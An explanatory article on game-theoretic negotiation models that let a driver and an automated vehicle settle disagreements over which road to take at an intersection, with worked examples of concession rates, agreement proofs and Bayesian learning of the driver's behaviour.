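# Negotiation and war-of-attrition models for settling disagreements between drivers and automated vehicles at intersections

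## What is decided when a driver and an automated vehicle disagree at an intersection?

A highly automated vehicle steers, brakes and keeps its lane by itself, but the person in the driver's seat may still care where it goes. Suppose such a car is approaching an intersection. The driver wants to turn left because that street looks clear. The automation, the car's decision-making software, ranks going straight above turning left because other vehicles have reported by radio that traffic is stopped two streets further along the left-hand route, where the driver cannot see it. The car can take only one of the two roads, and it will reach the intersection in about ten seconds.

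Two mathematical models describe how a driver and an automated vehicle could settle a disagreement as equals. One comes from negotiation theory, which studies how parties (usually computer programs) reach a deal by exchanging offers. The other is based on the war of attrition, a game theory model in which two rivals hold out, losing more the longer they wait, until one gives up. Simon Rothfuß, Sören Hohmann and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany adapted both to human-machine decisions from 2019 on. Rothfuß's doctoral thesis, *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making* (2022), gives the fullest account.

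The disagreement is between a driver and the automated vehicle they are in, not between road users over the right of way. Other cars matter only as traffic and as a source of data. *When Cooperation Should End* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) covers a different problem, in which vehicles negotiate manoeuvres with each other by radio.

### A choice between roads, not between steering angles

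Rothfuß divides driving into four levels. At the decomposition level, the driver or the automation works out which manoeuvres are possible. At the decision level, one of these manoeuvres is chosen. At the trajectory level, the chosen manoeuvre is turned into a path with speeds and safety distances, and at the action level, the driver or the automation steers and works the pedals. The disagreement at an intersection occurs at the decision level.

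On the lower levels, engineers already have a good way for human and machine to work together, which they call shared control. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, a review of the field, give its simplest form as a weighted sum:

u_s = λ·u_h + (1 − λ)·u_c

The driver's steering input is u_h, the controller's is u_c, and the vehicle receives u_s. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the driver's share, with λ = 1 meaning purely manual driving. In the haptic version, the driver and controller act on the same steering wheel, and the driver feels the controller pushing on it. In experiments cited by Wang and colleagues, this continuous contact worked better than abrupt switching between manual and automatic control and lowered drivers' workload.

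Blending works because the average of two steering angles is another steering angle. If the driver would pass a parked van at 1.2 metres and the controller at 0.8, the car can pass it at one metre, which is an acceptable compromise. Turning left and going straight on can't be blended this way, because the average of the two paths ends at the corner of a building, so one side has to give up its option. The steering wheel is also poorly suited to this kind of disagreement. A tug on it carries little information and needs interpreting, as Rothfuß points out, whereas a touchscreen can name the manoeuvre.

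Wang and colleagues also describe a higher form of sharing, in which the driver hands over whole subtasks. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control, for example, hands over speed control but keeps steering. This doesn't settle disagreements between two partners about the same choice, which should become more common as the lower levels of driving become automatic. Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level*, argue that more automation moves the interaction between human and machine up from stabilising the car to guiding and navigating it.

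### Settling it by rank

Most existing designs use a leader-follower scheme, in which either the driver or the automation always decides when the two disagree. The leader is nearly always the driver. This scheme is easy to build, because the software needs no model of how people behave in a dispute, and it leaves no doubt about who is responsible. The disadvantage is that the driver can turn left into a traffic jam even when there are good grounds for the automation's choice of another route.

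Putting the automation in the lead makes the opposite error. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, acts whether or not the driver agrees, and few people would object, since a skid leaves no time to consult the driver. But when the decision is which road to take, the driver may see what the software misses, for example if something blocks a sensor or a lorry has just stopped in the road straight ahead. Under this design, the driver can do nothing about it short of switching the system off.

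A milder arrangement keeps the driver in charge and has the automation advise. In the "conduct-by-wire" concept, the driver picks manoeuvres on a touchscreen or similar interface, the display marks the one the software recommends, and the car carries out the driver's choice. Rothfuß reports better joint performance, less workload and good acceptance in experiments with this concept, so advice is a serious alternative. However, the driver can still dismiss a good reason for a recommendation. It is also hard to decide how much to show, because an arrow alone gives the driver too little to judge by and a full traffic picture is more than anyone can take in while approaching a junction.

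Then there are designs in which authority shifts. *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) contains a compact example, again for steering. A cooperation index CI adds up, over a short stretch of recent time Δt, the product of the driver's steering input δ_d and the controller's δ_c, and the automation's share of the steering, σ, follows from it:

CI(t) = ∫ δ_d(τ)·δ_c(τ) dτ, taken from t − Δt to t

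σ = 0.5 + κ·CI(t)

The constant κ scales the effect. When the driver and the automation steer the same way, the product is positive and the automation's share rises above one half. When they steer in opposite directions, the product is negative and the driver's share is larger. The automation therefore has the least influence when it disagrees with the driver, which is when its input might be useful. Rothfuß finds the same pattern in a family of older systems, including robots that help a person carry a table. The car could instead take over while the driver is distracted and hand back control when the driver looks up, but it would then do so even if there were still good reason to take the road the automation had chosen.

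Recent work has not filled this gap. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, participants could override the car by steering. Some felt that the system understood them when the wheel resisted only slightly and they gained control immediately. One felt less like they were working together with the car when they had to correct it because its planned action differed from theirs. These are individual drivers' remarks about overriding the steering, not about choosing a turn in advance. *DEV* (2025), a framework for matching the degree of automation to the risk, leaves open how the driver and automation should cooperate.

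### The argument for equal authority

Equal authority means that neither partner has the right to overrule the other while they are making a joint decision. (Rothfuß calls such partners "emancipated".) The main argument for it is that each has information the other lacks. The automation has long-range traffic data, while the driver sees the junction itself, often more accurately than the software does, because traffic changes by the second and the software's data may be outdated or wrong.

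An example from the thesis shows how this turns into a disagreement. It uses utility, a number for how much a partner values an option. The automation "prefers" a road only in the sense that its software computes a higher utility for it. Rothfuß calculates utility as a weighted sum of scores between 0 and 1, with weights that add up to one, and the example uses two scores. The first covers the time to the destination, including traffic further on, and equals the shortest time on offer divided by the option's own time. The second covers the delay at the junction itself and equals one minus the option's share of all the local delays.

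| | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 390 | 140 | 80 |
| Delay at this junction | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Score for time to destination | 0.21 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Score for local delay | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The automation in this example weighs only the time to the destination, so it ranks right first. The simulated driver weighs only the local delay, and ranks straight on first and right last. Neither ranking is unreasonable. Weighing both rows of scores equally would put straight on first, with 0.79 against 0.60 for right, but nobody in the car sees both rows.

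Sharing information can settle some disagreements. If the car displays "left: four minutes longer", most drivers will drop the idea of turning left, and no theory of negotiation is needed. Rothfuß accepts this for simple cases. Partners who have the same information and want the same thing agree trivially, and a navigation system informing a driver who has nothing to add comes close to that. The objection to relying on shared information is that such cases are rare. The driver cannot type in what the junction looks like within a few seconds, and the two may want different things even when they know the same facts. Still, the car can easily send the driver one number, so equal authority has to be justified by the disputes that remain afterward.

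Rothfuß argues that equal authority could help there because the process of giving way can combine what the two partners know without either having to explain it. A partner that sees little difference between the roads gives way early, while one with a lot to lose holds out, so the road they take reflects what both know. This depends on holding out being a sign of high stakes. With people it may be a sign of stubbornness, which is why so much of the Karlsruhe work studies how people actually concede.

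Two further arguments for equal partnership are weaker. The first is that it has worked well for steering, so it might also work for choosing manoeuvres, but the two levels are so different that this is little more than a reason to try it. The second is that people who only supervise a machine lose track of what it is doing and react badly when they need to intervene, whereas a driver who helps choose the manoeuvres might stay alert. As direct evidence, *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making Outperforms Individualism and Autonomy* (Rothfus, Worner and colleagues, 2023) reports gains in performance, trust and satisfaction in a simulator experiment.

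### The argument against it

Liability is the hardest objection. If the driver leads, the driver is liable for the result. If the car turned right because the driver gave way to the software after six seconds, it is much less clear who is liable. Rothfuß sets the question aside as outside the scope of a technical thesis, which is reasonable for the mathematics but gives manufacturers no guidance. Soeffker and Shyshova (2025) note that in practice designers often give humans the final decision for legal, safety and moral reasons, but ask whether that is right where people are known to be unreliable and the machine decides better. The same question applies to equal authority, because if one side is more reliable, giving the other an equal say makes the outcome worse.

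Drivers may also dislike a car that resists their decisions. A car that always follows the driver never gets in the way, which is why several research groups have tried to eliminate conflicts. The simulator results provide some evidence on whether people tolerate this resistance.

People must be able to switch the automation off. Rothfuß holds that equal authority leaves this right untouched, since the equality covers only the process of reaching a joint decision. That is formally correct, but in practice the driver can end any dispute by switching the automation off, so the equality lasts only as long as the driver chooses not to do so. It also ends if the two have not agreed by the time the car reaches the intersection. One of them must then prevail, and the negotiation and war-of-attrition models differ on which.

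### What both models take for granted

Both models rest on the same picture of the situation, and a real junction fits some parts of it better than others.

The driver and the automation must jointly choose one manoeuvre from a small set of decision options. Rothfuß suggests about four options, because psychologists estimate that a person can attend to about four things at once. An ordinary crossroads is within that limit. Both partners must also know the same options, and every option must be valid for both. But a driver may want to turn into a street that the map marks as closed, or the software may offer a lane that roadworks have blocked since the morning. Rothfuß admits that guaranteeing a common list is difficult in practice.

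Each partner knows only its own utilities, which game theorists call incomplete information. This is realistic for the driver's utilities, since software cannot read a person's reasons, and Rothfuß assumes the same of the vehicle's utilities for symmetry. The partners communicate by making offers, which signal that they would accept a given option. For instance, the driver might tap an arrow on the touchscreen. A real driver might also say "I have to collect my daughter", which would settle many disputes immediately, but the models do not include reasons.

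Either side can make an offer at any moment. Negotiating programs usually take turns or move simultaneously, but people act when they are ready and, by a computer's standards, rarely. An offer cannot be withdrawn, and each new offer must be a concession, meaning an option that the side making it values less than its earlier offers. Rothfuß introduced this rule to keep the mathematics manageable, but it can easily fail in traffic. A driver who has accepted going straight on and then sees a delivery van stop across the lane will rightly want to take the offer back.

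Both partners pursue their own utility, but with bounded rationality, meaning that they think only a few steps ahead. Rothfuß draws on a theory that classifies players by the number of steps. A player on level 0 acts at random, a player on level 1 assumes that everyone else is on level 0, and so on. In experiments, most people reason at level 1 or 2, and at level 3 at most. The models therefore leave out endless chains of reasoning such as "the car thinks that I think that it thinks".

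Another assumption is that the driver and the vehicle are equally good at deciding, meaning that neither always outperforms the other. This assumption matters most to the argument, because without it there is no good reason to give both an equal say. It can easily be false, since a driver who has been reading for half an hour is a poor judge of the intersection ahead, and so is a car with a blocked sensor. The models include no test for either condition.

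Lastly, the partners need pressure to agree, either from a deadline or from a loss that grows while they disagree. The car's arrival at the junction sets a deadline, but it may not leave enough time to negotiate. Rothfuß allows three seconds per option, based on how long people need to perceive and react to something in traffic, so four options take twelve seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 165 metres in that time, which can be more than the distance between junctions in a dense street grid. Rothfuß excludes highly time-critical situations, so a driver would not negotiate with the car about how to avoid a pedestrian.

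### An example conflict

The examples of each model use the same set of numbers, taken from scenario S3 of a study that the Karlsruhe group ran in 2020. Rothfuß reports that participants chose among four buttons on a screen, each marked with its value to them, while a program chose among the same buttons using values the participants could not see. The buttons did not stand for particular roads, but at a crossroads they can be thought of as left, straight on, right and turning back.

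| Option | Utility for the driver | Utility for the automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 |

The driver and the automation have 12 seconds to agree. The driver opens with option 1 and the automation with option 4, and they agree as soon as one of them offers something the other has already offered. If both work down their lists in order, agreement takes exactly three concessions in total. They settle on option 4 if the driver makes all three, option 1 if the automation makes all three, and option 3 if the driver makes two and the automation one.

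The driver loses 2 points with each concession. The automation loses 4 points with its first concession, from option 4 to option 3, and only 1 point with each one after that. Option 3 is an even split, but it has the lowest total of the four options, 6 points compared with 8 for option 1 or option 4, so it is not obviously the best result. Neither the driver nor the automation can work any of this out, because each sees only one column of the table.

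## How does the negotiation model reach an agreement?

In the negotiation model, the driver and the automation each begin with their favourite option and accept less favourable ones as the intersection gets closer. The procedure comes from research on computer programs that bargain with each other, and Rothfuß had to change several parts of it for a human partner.

### From bargaining programs to a driver

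*Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes a typical case from British Telecom. Several departments, including customer service, design and legal, had to contribute before the company could quote a customer a price for a new network. A software agent represented each department and bargained with the others over matters such as price, quality and completion time. Each agent scored possible contracts with a weighted sum, kept its scores private and sometimes faced a hard deadline. Faratin and colleagues concluded that no agent could work out the best deal for both sides, because it didn't know the other side's scoring function. It could only look for a deal that the other side would accept and that scored as high as possible on its own scale. The driver and the automation face the same limit, since neither knows how the other scores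 a deal.

*What to Bid and When to Stop* (Baarslag, 2014) divides a negotiating program into a part that chooses the next offer, a part that estimates the opponent's preferences and a part that decides when to accept. Rothfuß keeps this division. The part that estimates preferences lets the vehicle adapt to its driver, but the basic model reaches agreements without it.

Baarslag's agents take turns making offers. In a car, strict turn-taking could stop the negotiation whenever the driver was watching a cyclist instead of the touchscreen, because the automation would have to wait for an answer before making its next offer. The Karlsruhe group avoids this with an asynchronous protocol, which lets either side make an offer at any time. The only restriction is that, after the opening offers, the two may not make offers at the same instant.

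Bargaining programs also usually have a "conflict deal", an outcome that both sides accept in advance in case they fail to agree. This is hard to arrange between equals at an intersection. If the conflict deal were to go straight on, whichever partner preferred that could refuse everything else and wait, so the choice of conflict deal would already decide the outcome. The software also doesn't have the driver's utilities, so it can't pick a fallback that is fair to both. Rothfuß uses no conflict deal, which means the model has to produce an agreement before the deadline.

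That requirement also limits how the partners can concede. Some bargaining programs use tit-for-tat, conceding only as much as the other side does, and two such programs can bargain forever. Rothfuß instead bases concessions on elapsed time. This had worked in an experiment by Vahidov and colleagues (2014), in which programs bargained with people as buyers and sellers and got better results than the people did. However, those negotiations ran over several days, so they are weak evidence about a twelve-second decision.

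Rothfuss, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) presented the first version of the model in *A Concept for Human-Machine Negotiation in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*. It introduced the free timing of offers and let utilities change during the negotiation. They tested it only in simulation, on the choice of an evasive manoeuvre. Changing utilities are realistic, but they can give a partner good reason to go back on a concession. According to Rothfuß, they also make it harder to guarantee an agreement and to learn how the other side negotiates. The later versions therefore fix all utilities at the start, which means assuming that the situation at the junction doesn't change for up to twelve seconds.

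### How the demands fall

For an option o, the weighted sum that gives a partner's utility is

u(o) = w₁·b₁(o) + w₂·b₂(o) + …

Each b is one of the scores, and each w is its weight. Rothfuß adds the condition that no partner may value two options equally. In the thesis's example with three roads, if a partner put about 65 per cent of the weight on the time to the destination and the rest on the local delay, turning right and going straight would have equal value. The model would then have no rule for which to offer first. Real drivers often don't care which of two roads they take, so this condition limits both the people and the software that the model can describe.

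Both partners open with the option they value most. They may do this simultaneously, and the clock starts at t = 0 once both opening offers are on the table. From then on, each partner has a target utility, the least it still insists on at a given moment:

u_target(t) = u_max · (1 − (t/T)^(1/ε))

Here u_max is the utility of the partner's favourite option, T is the deadline and ε is the concession rate. The target falls from u_max at t = 0, when only the favourite option is acceptable, to zero at t = T, when any option is acceptable. The concession rate determines how the target falls between these times, as the following values show for u_max = 1.

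| Share of the time used | Target at ε = 0.2 | Target at ε = 1 | Target at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 75% | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A partner with ε = 0.2 has conceded very little halfway through the negotiation and gives up most of its demand in the last quarter. A partner with ε = 2 has given up half of its demand after a quarter of the time.

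The next offer follows from the target. At every moment, a partner looks for the option whose utility is closest to the target without falling below it, and offers that option if it hasn't done so already. In other words, it makes a new offer as soon as the target has dropped to the utility of the next option on its list. Setting the target equal to an option's utility u and rearranging gives the time of the offer:

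t = T · (1 − u/u_max)^ε

Utilities affect when a driver concedes only through the ratio u/u_max. A driver who cares a great deal about the choice, with utilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, therefore concedes at exactly the same moments as one who hardly cares, with utilities of 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. The timing depends on how much worse the second-best road is relative to the best, but not on how much the choice matters to the driver, unless ε happens to reflect that.

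A partner accepts if any offer the other side has made so far is worth at least as much to it as its own current offer. (In the 2020 version of the model, Rothfuß and colleagues compared only the other side's current offer. In the thesis, earlier offers count too, since they remain open.) Each partner works down its own list in order, so it has already offered everything it values more than its current offer. The two partners therefore agree as soon as both have offered the same option.

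In an example with the three roads, ε = 1 for both partners. The driver first offers straight on, and the automation offers right. After 20 per cent of the time, the driver also offers left, but this is the automation's worst option, so they still don't agree. After 43 per cent, the automation offers straight on, and they agree. Rothfuß's own simulation, in which offers also carried a signal of their importance, ended with the same road. Straight on also came out best when both sets of scores counted equally, so in this case the partners reached the best road overall even though each knew only its own scores. This was an easy case, though, because straight on was already the driver's first choice.

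A target utility can also depend on the human's behaviour instead of on time. *Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning* (2024) models a human and a machine jointly choosing a path, and sets the target at 1 minus a loss that the automation will accept. The automation calculates this loss from how stubborn the human is, conceding more to a stubborn human and less to a compliant one. The paper calls this tit-for-tat, although the term usually means answering stubbornness with stubbornness. The rule makes a deadlock between two stubborn partners less likely, but it also rewards the human for being stubborn.

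### The example conflict, step by step

Dividing both partners' utilities in the example conflict by 7 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. For options 1 to 4, the driver's utilities become 1, 0.71, 0.43 and 0.14, and the automation's become 0.14, 0.29, 0.43 and 1. In this example, the deadline is 12 seconds, the automation concedes at a steady rate (ε = 1), and the driver concedes late (ε = 0.2). The driver's ε is close to the average that Rothfuß measured in people.

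| Time | Driver's target | Automation's target | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | The driver offers option 1, the automation option 4 |
| 6.9 s | 0.94 | 0.43 | The automation offers option 3 |
| 8.6 s | 0.81 | 0.29 | The automation offers option 2 |
| 9.3 s | 0.71 | 0.22 | The driver offers option 2, and they agree |

The automation's first concession comes after 12 × (1 − 3/7) = 6.9 seconds and its second after 12 × (1 − 2/7) = 8.6 seconds. The driver's first comes after 12 × (1 − 5/7)^0.2 = 9.3 seconds. By then the automation has offered option 2, so the negotiation ends there, with 5 points for the driver and 2 for the automation.

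At ε = 1, the automation waits about 1.7 seconds for each point it would lose by conceding. Its first concession gives up 4 points and comes after 6.9 seconds, and the next gives up one point and comes 1.7 seconds later. Higher stakes therefore mean a longer wait, as the argument for equal authority requires.

In this negotiation, however, the partner with less at stake held out longer. The driver stood to lose only 2 points by making a first concession but waited 9.3 seconds to make it, longer than the automation waited before giving up 4 points. The difference in their concession rates (ε) outweighed the difference in stakes. Keeping the driver's rate at 0.2 and changing only the automation's shows how much the outcome depends on the automation's rate.

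| Automation's ε | Agreement | Time | Points for driver | Points for automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Option 1 | 8.8 s | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | Option 2 | 9.3 s | 5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | Option 3 | 11.3 s | 3 | 3 |
| 0.05 | Option 4 | 11.6 s | 1 | 7 |

Any of the four options can win, even though neither side's utilities change. The outcome therefore reflects the partners' information only if they concede at similar rates. If one concedes more slowly, it gets its preferred option more often, whether or not it has better reasons. Slow concession also delays agreement. In the table, the automation gets its preferred option only 0.4 seconds before the deadline.

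### Why the two always agree

Rothfuß proves that the partners always agree before the deadline under three conditions. Both must follow the rules above, both must check their targets continuously, and after the opening offers they must never make offers at the same instant. Writing A for the automation and D for the driver, the last condition is

(1 − u_A(x)/u_A,max)^ε_A ≠ (1 − u_D(y)/u_D,max)^ε_D

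for every option x except the automation's favourite and every option y except the driver's. Each side of the expression is the time of an offer as a fraction of T.

The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that the deadline, T, has arrived without an agreement. Each partner's target utility falls steadily and reaches zero only at T, so before then each has offered every option it values above zero. If a partner values even its worst option above zero, it has offered the entire list, including the other side's opening offer, so the two must have agreed already. Disagreement at the deadline is therefore possible only if both partners have a worst option worth exactly zero. Both would then offer those options at the same instant, T, which the third condition rules out.

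If both partners follow the model, this last case can arise only when there are two options. Suppose the driver can only turn left or right and values left at 1 and right at 0, while the automation has the opposite utilities. Both hold out until T and then switch at the same moment. With three or more options, each partner has offered all but one before the deadline, so their offers must overlap. An ordinary crossroads has three options, so simultaneous offers there don't prevent agreement, but they do carry a different danger.

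The driver and the automation can end up agreeing on two options at once, as happens in another scenario from the group's 2020 study, S1. The driver values the four options at 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the automation values them at 1, 3, 5 and 7. If both have ε = 0.2, they make their first concessions at 9.3 seconds, the driver to option 2 and the automation to option 3, without reaching agreement. At 10.7 seconds the driver concedes to option 3 and the automation to option 2. Both sides have now offered options 2 and 3, but the car can take only one of them. Option 2 is worth 5 points to the driver and 3 to the automation, and option 3 is worth the reverse.

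A tiny difference is enough to break the tie. If the automation's concession rate were 0.21 instead of 0.20, it would offer option 2 about 0.06 seconds before the driver's second concession, and the driver would get the better deal. Nobody can time a tap on a touchscreen that precisely, so when two similar partners have mirror-image preferences, chance decides between them. (Some ties do no harm. If both partners in the example conflict have the same concession rate, both offer option 3 at the same moment, which is simply an agreement.)

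Rothfuß considers an exact tie between a person and a computer nearly impossible in practice. But software checks its target at intervals, so two offers can fall within the same interval. The program running the negotiation then has to put them in order, and its rule for doing so will sometimes determine which road the car takes.

### What the guarantee means in a real car

The proof assumes that both partners follow the model, but a designer can program only one of them. A driver may tap one arrow and then do nothing. Rothfuß's practical solution is to make sure the automation's worst option has a utility above zero. The automation then offers every option before the deadline, including the one the driver asked for.

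In the example conflict, suppose the driver offers option 1 and never concedes. With ε = 1, the automation offers option 3 at 6.9 seconds, option 2 at 8.6 seconds and option 1 at 10.3 seconds. They agree on option 1, which gives the driver all 7 points and the automation 1. With ε = 0.2, the result is the same, but the driver waits 11.6 seconds. Agreement is certain because the automation yields. Rothfuß acknowledges this and adds that it matches current legal requirements. However, this yielding weakens the claim to equal authority, since a driver willing to wait always gets their first choice.

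Even this one-sided guarantee depends on details of the software. With a very low concession rate, the last concessions come close together just before the deadline. At ε = 0.05, the automation in the example conflict would offer option 1 after 11.91 seconds. If the program checked its target ten times a second, the target would still be slightly too high at 11.9 seconds, and the next check would come at the deadline.

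When the automation offers a road also depends on how the software calculates utility. In the example with three roads, even left, the slowest road, has a utility of 0.21 for the automation, which at ε = 1 offers it after 79 per cent of the available time. For a later driving simulator experiment, Rothfuß subtracted each road's time to the destination from the longest time and divided the result by the difference between the longest and shortest times. This spreads the roads over the whole scale from 0 to 1, so the slowest road has a utility of zero. An automation that counts only the time to the destination, as the one in that experiment did, would offer the slowest road only at the deadline. If the driver insists on that road throughout, the two won't agree before time runs out. Rothfuß deliberately left this case out of the negotiation model, so the designer of the vehicle has to decide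 who prevails.

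## How does the negotiating vehicle learn a driver's behaviour and adapt to it?

In the negotiation model, the outcome depends heavily on how fast each side concedes. Given the driver's concession rate, the automation could choose its own rate to reach a better or quicker agreement. The full model therefore adds one part that estimates how the driver negotiates and another that adjusts the automation's concession rate in response.

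Bargaining programs already learn and adapt in similar ways. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes an algorithm that classifies an opponent's concessions as accelerating, decelerating or steady and adjusts its own concession curve accordingly. It also describes work by Hindriks and Tykhonov, who estimated an opponent's preferences from its bids. Bargaining programs can exchange many bids, but a driver approaching a crossroads may make only one or two offers, so the Karlsruhe group needed a method that works with very little evidence.

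### Estimating how the driver negotiates

Rothfuß considered two methods for learning a driver's behaviour. Nonlinear least squares finds the parameters that best fit the observed offers, while Bayesian learning starts with a list of hypotheses and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. They performed about equally well in simulation. Rothfuß chose Bayesian learning because it can handle uncertainty about the model, and real drivers may not negotiate as the model assumes.

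Each hypothesis is a complete guess about the driver, consisting of a concession rate and a set of utility weights. For the driving simulator experiment, Rothfuß used six possible concession rates (0.1 to 1.1 in steps of 0.2) and six possible weights for the time to the destination (0 to 1 in steps of 0.2). Combining them gives a grid of 36 hypotheses, which all start with the same probability. After each offer, the automation applies Bayes' rule:

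new p(h) = p(h) · p(o|h) / [sum of p(h′) · p(o|h′) over all hypotheses h′]

Here p(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before the update, and p(o|h) is the probability that a driver described by h would make offer o at this moment. Since the model is deterministic, p(o|h) is 1 if the hypothesis predicts the driver's current offer and 0 if it doesn't. The update therefore eliminates every hypothesis that doesn't fit the offer and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. The automation's estimate is the average of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, and their standard deviation σ measures how uncertain the estimate is.

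The vehicle can narrow down a driver's weights from the order of the driver's offers. In the example with three roads, a driver who first offers straight on must give the time to the destination a weight below about 0.65, because otherwise the driver would have offered right first. This rules out weights of 0.8 and 1. If the driver offers left next, that also rules out 0.6, since a driver with that weight would prefer right to left.

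The timing of a driver's offers gives information about the concession rate, but it also depends on the weights, so the vehicle can't infer both from one offer. Suppose the driver offers left halfway to the deadline. This fits a driver who cares only about the local delay and has a concession rate of 0.43. It fits equally well a driver who puts 40 per cent of the weight on the time to the destination and has a rate of 0.61, because this driver sees a larger gap between the first and second choices and so waits longer at any given rate.

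The automation can also learn from the time a driver waits without making a new offer. In the example conflict with four options and a 12-second deadline, suppose the automation knows the driver's utilities (7, 5, 3 and 1) and considers only four concession rates: 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2. A driver with a rate of 2 would make a second offer after 1.0 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds for a rate of 1, 6.4 seconds for 0.5 and 9.3 seconds for 0.2. Each time one of these times passes without an offer, the automation can rule out the corresponding rate.

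| Time without a second offer | Remaining concession rates | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Over 1.0 s | 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Over 3.4 s | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Over 6.4 s | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |

After 7 seconds, only 0.2 is left, although the driver has made no move since the opening offer. Rothfuß notes that the automation can update its estimate while the driver does nothing, but found updates most effective when the driver makes a new offer.

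Permanently excluding hypotheses would be risky because drivers can change. Suppose the same conflict occurs at the next junction, but this time the driver offers option 2 after 4 seconds. Of the four concession rates, only a rate of 1 fits this offer, and the automation has already reduced its probability to zero. Every term in Bayes' rule would be zero, so the update would have no result. To prevent this, the automation returns a little probability to the excluded hypotheses before each update. Rothfuß found that redistributing 10 per cent of the total probability worked well. The concession rate of 1 then has a small probability before the driver's offer and all of the probability afterward.

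### Choosing the automation's own concession rate

Once the automation has an estimate of the driver's parameters, it can calculate how the negotiation would go for each concession rate it might use itself, including which option the two would agree on and when. It then picks the rate with the highest value of

final utility × β^(time to agreement)

The final utility is what the agreed option is worth to the automation. The designer sets β, which is at most 1 and determines how much of that value is left after each unit of time, so a lower β means more value is lost by waiting. If several concession rates give the same result, the automation takes the highest, on the grounds that conceding sooner takes less effort. Adaptation changes only the concession rate, and therefore how hard the automation bargains. Its utilities stay the same, so it still prefers the same roads.

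The thesis calls the final utility in this formula a "loss of utility". That can't be right, because the formula maximises it, so the automation would be seeking the greatest loss. Rothfuß and colleagues call it the utility in an earlier version of the same formula.

To apply the rule to the example conflict, suppose the automation has correctly estimated the driver's concession rate as 0.2 and may choose its own rate from 0.05 to 5. The table gives the best result the automation can get from each option, with utility in points and time in seconds.

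| Automation's ε | Agreement | Time | Points for automation | Value at β = 0.95 | Value at β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Option 4 | 11.6 s | 7 | 3.85 | 0.110 |
| 0.3 | Option 3 | 10.7 s | 3 | 1.73 | 0.065 |
| 1 | Option 2 | 9.3 s | 2 | 1.24 | 0.071 |
| 5 | Option 1 | 5.6 s | 1 | 0.75 | 0.138 |

With β = 0.95, the automation should hold out until the driver accepts its first choice, option 4, after 11.6 seconds. With β = 0.7, it should accept the driver's first choice, option 1, after 5.6 seconds. The switch comes at a β of about 0.73. The two compromises, options 2 and 3, are not the best choice at any value of β, so in this conflict the rule makes the automation either hold out for its own first choice or accept the driver's.

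The range of concession rates that the designer allows matters just as much. If the highest permitted rate were 2 instead of 5, the automation could not offer option 1 until 8.8 seconds. Giving way would then be worth only 0.043 at β = 0.7, so the automation would hold out after all. For the driving simulator, Rothfuß allowed only rates from 0.1 to 0.5. In the example conflict, this rules out both extremes, and the automation would choose 0.3 and agree on option 3 at either value of β. (A rate of 0.2 leads to the same agreement at the same time, so here the automation takes the higher of the two.)

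The automation doesn't necessarily switch to the best rate immediately, since its estimate of the driver may still be poor. It moves part of the way:

new ε = old ε + α · (best ε − old ε)

α = average of max(1 − σ/r, 0) over the estimated parameters

The risk parameter r, between 0 and 1, sets how much uncertainty the automation tolerates. If the standard deviation σ of every estimated parameter is at least r, α is zero and the concession rate does not change. If the estimates are certain, α is 1 and the automation goes straight to the best rate.

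In the example of the silent driver, an automation with r = 0.3 would not adapt during the first 3.4 seconds. Between 3.4 and 6.4 seconds, σ is 0.15 and α is 0.5. The estimate of the driver's rate is then 0.35, and at β = 0.95 the automation's best response is a rate of just under 0.1. An automation that started at ε = 1 would therefore move about halfway there in one step, to 0.55. The more cautious setting of r = 0.2, which Rothfuß used in the simulator, would reduce α to 0.25.

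This rule pursues the automation's own utility, so it fits poorly with the argument for equal authority, which depends on both partners conceding at similar rates. An automation that estimates the driver's rate could copy it, which in the example conflict would lead to option 3, the even split. Under the published rule, the automation instead uses the estimate to calculate how much utility it can obtain. Rothfuß's framework would allow a different objective, since the designer can replace the adaptation rule without changing the rest of the model.

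### The published simulations

Rothfuß and colleagues tested both parts in 2020 on the example with three roads, and the thesis repeats the simulation with small changes. A second program simulated the driver, and both sides started with a concession rate of 1. The automation could make offers at regular intervals, while the simulated driver acted at random times. Each offer also had one of three levels of importance, so there were nine possible signals instead of three.

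Without adaptation, the driver and the automation agreed to go straight on. During the negotiation, the automation's estimates of the driver's concession rate and weight moved towards the true values. The biggest improvements came when the driver changed direction or level of importance.

With adaptation switched on (β = 0.8 and r = 0.3), the automation lowered its concession rate once its estimates had begun to settle, and the simulated driver agreed to go right, the automation's first choice. A rough calculation that ignores the importance levels shows why waiting was better for the automation. The simulated driver would offer right after 80 per cent of the available time. Time in the simulation runs from 0 to 1, so the automation would receive a value of 1 × 0.8^0.8 = 0.84 after waiting that long, compared with at most 0.57 for going straight on without delay. The simulated driver was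 also estimating the automation's behaviour, and its estimates followed the falling concession rate with a short delay.

The simulation shows that the method can work under favourable conditions. The simulated driver followed exactly the model that the automation assumed, and the extra signals gave the automation more evidence than plain offers would. In the group's study with human participants, only a third used such signals intensively.

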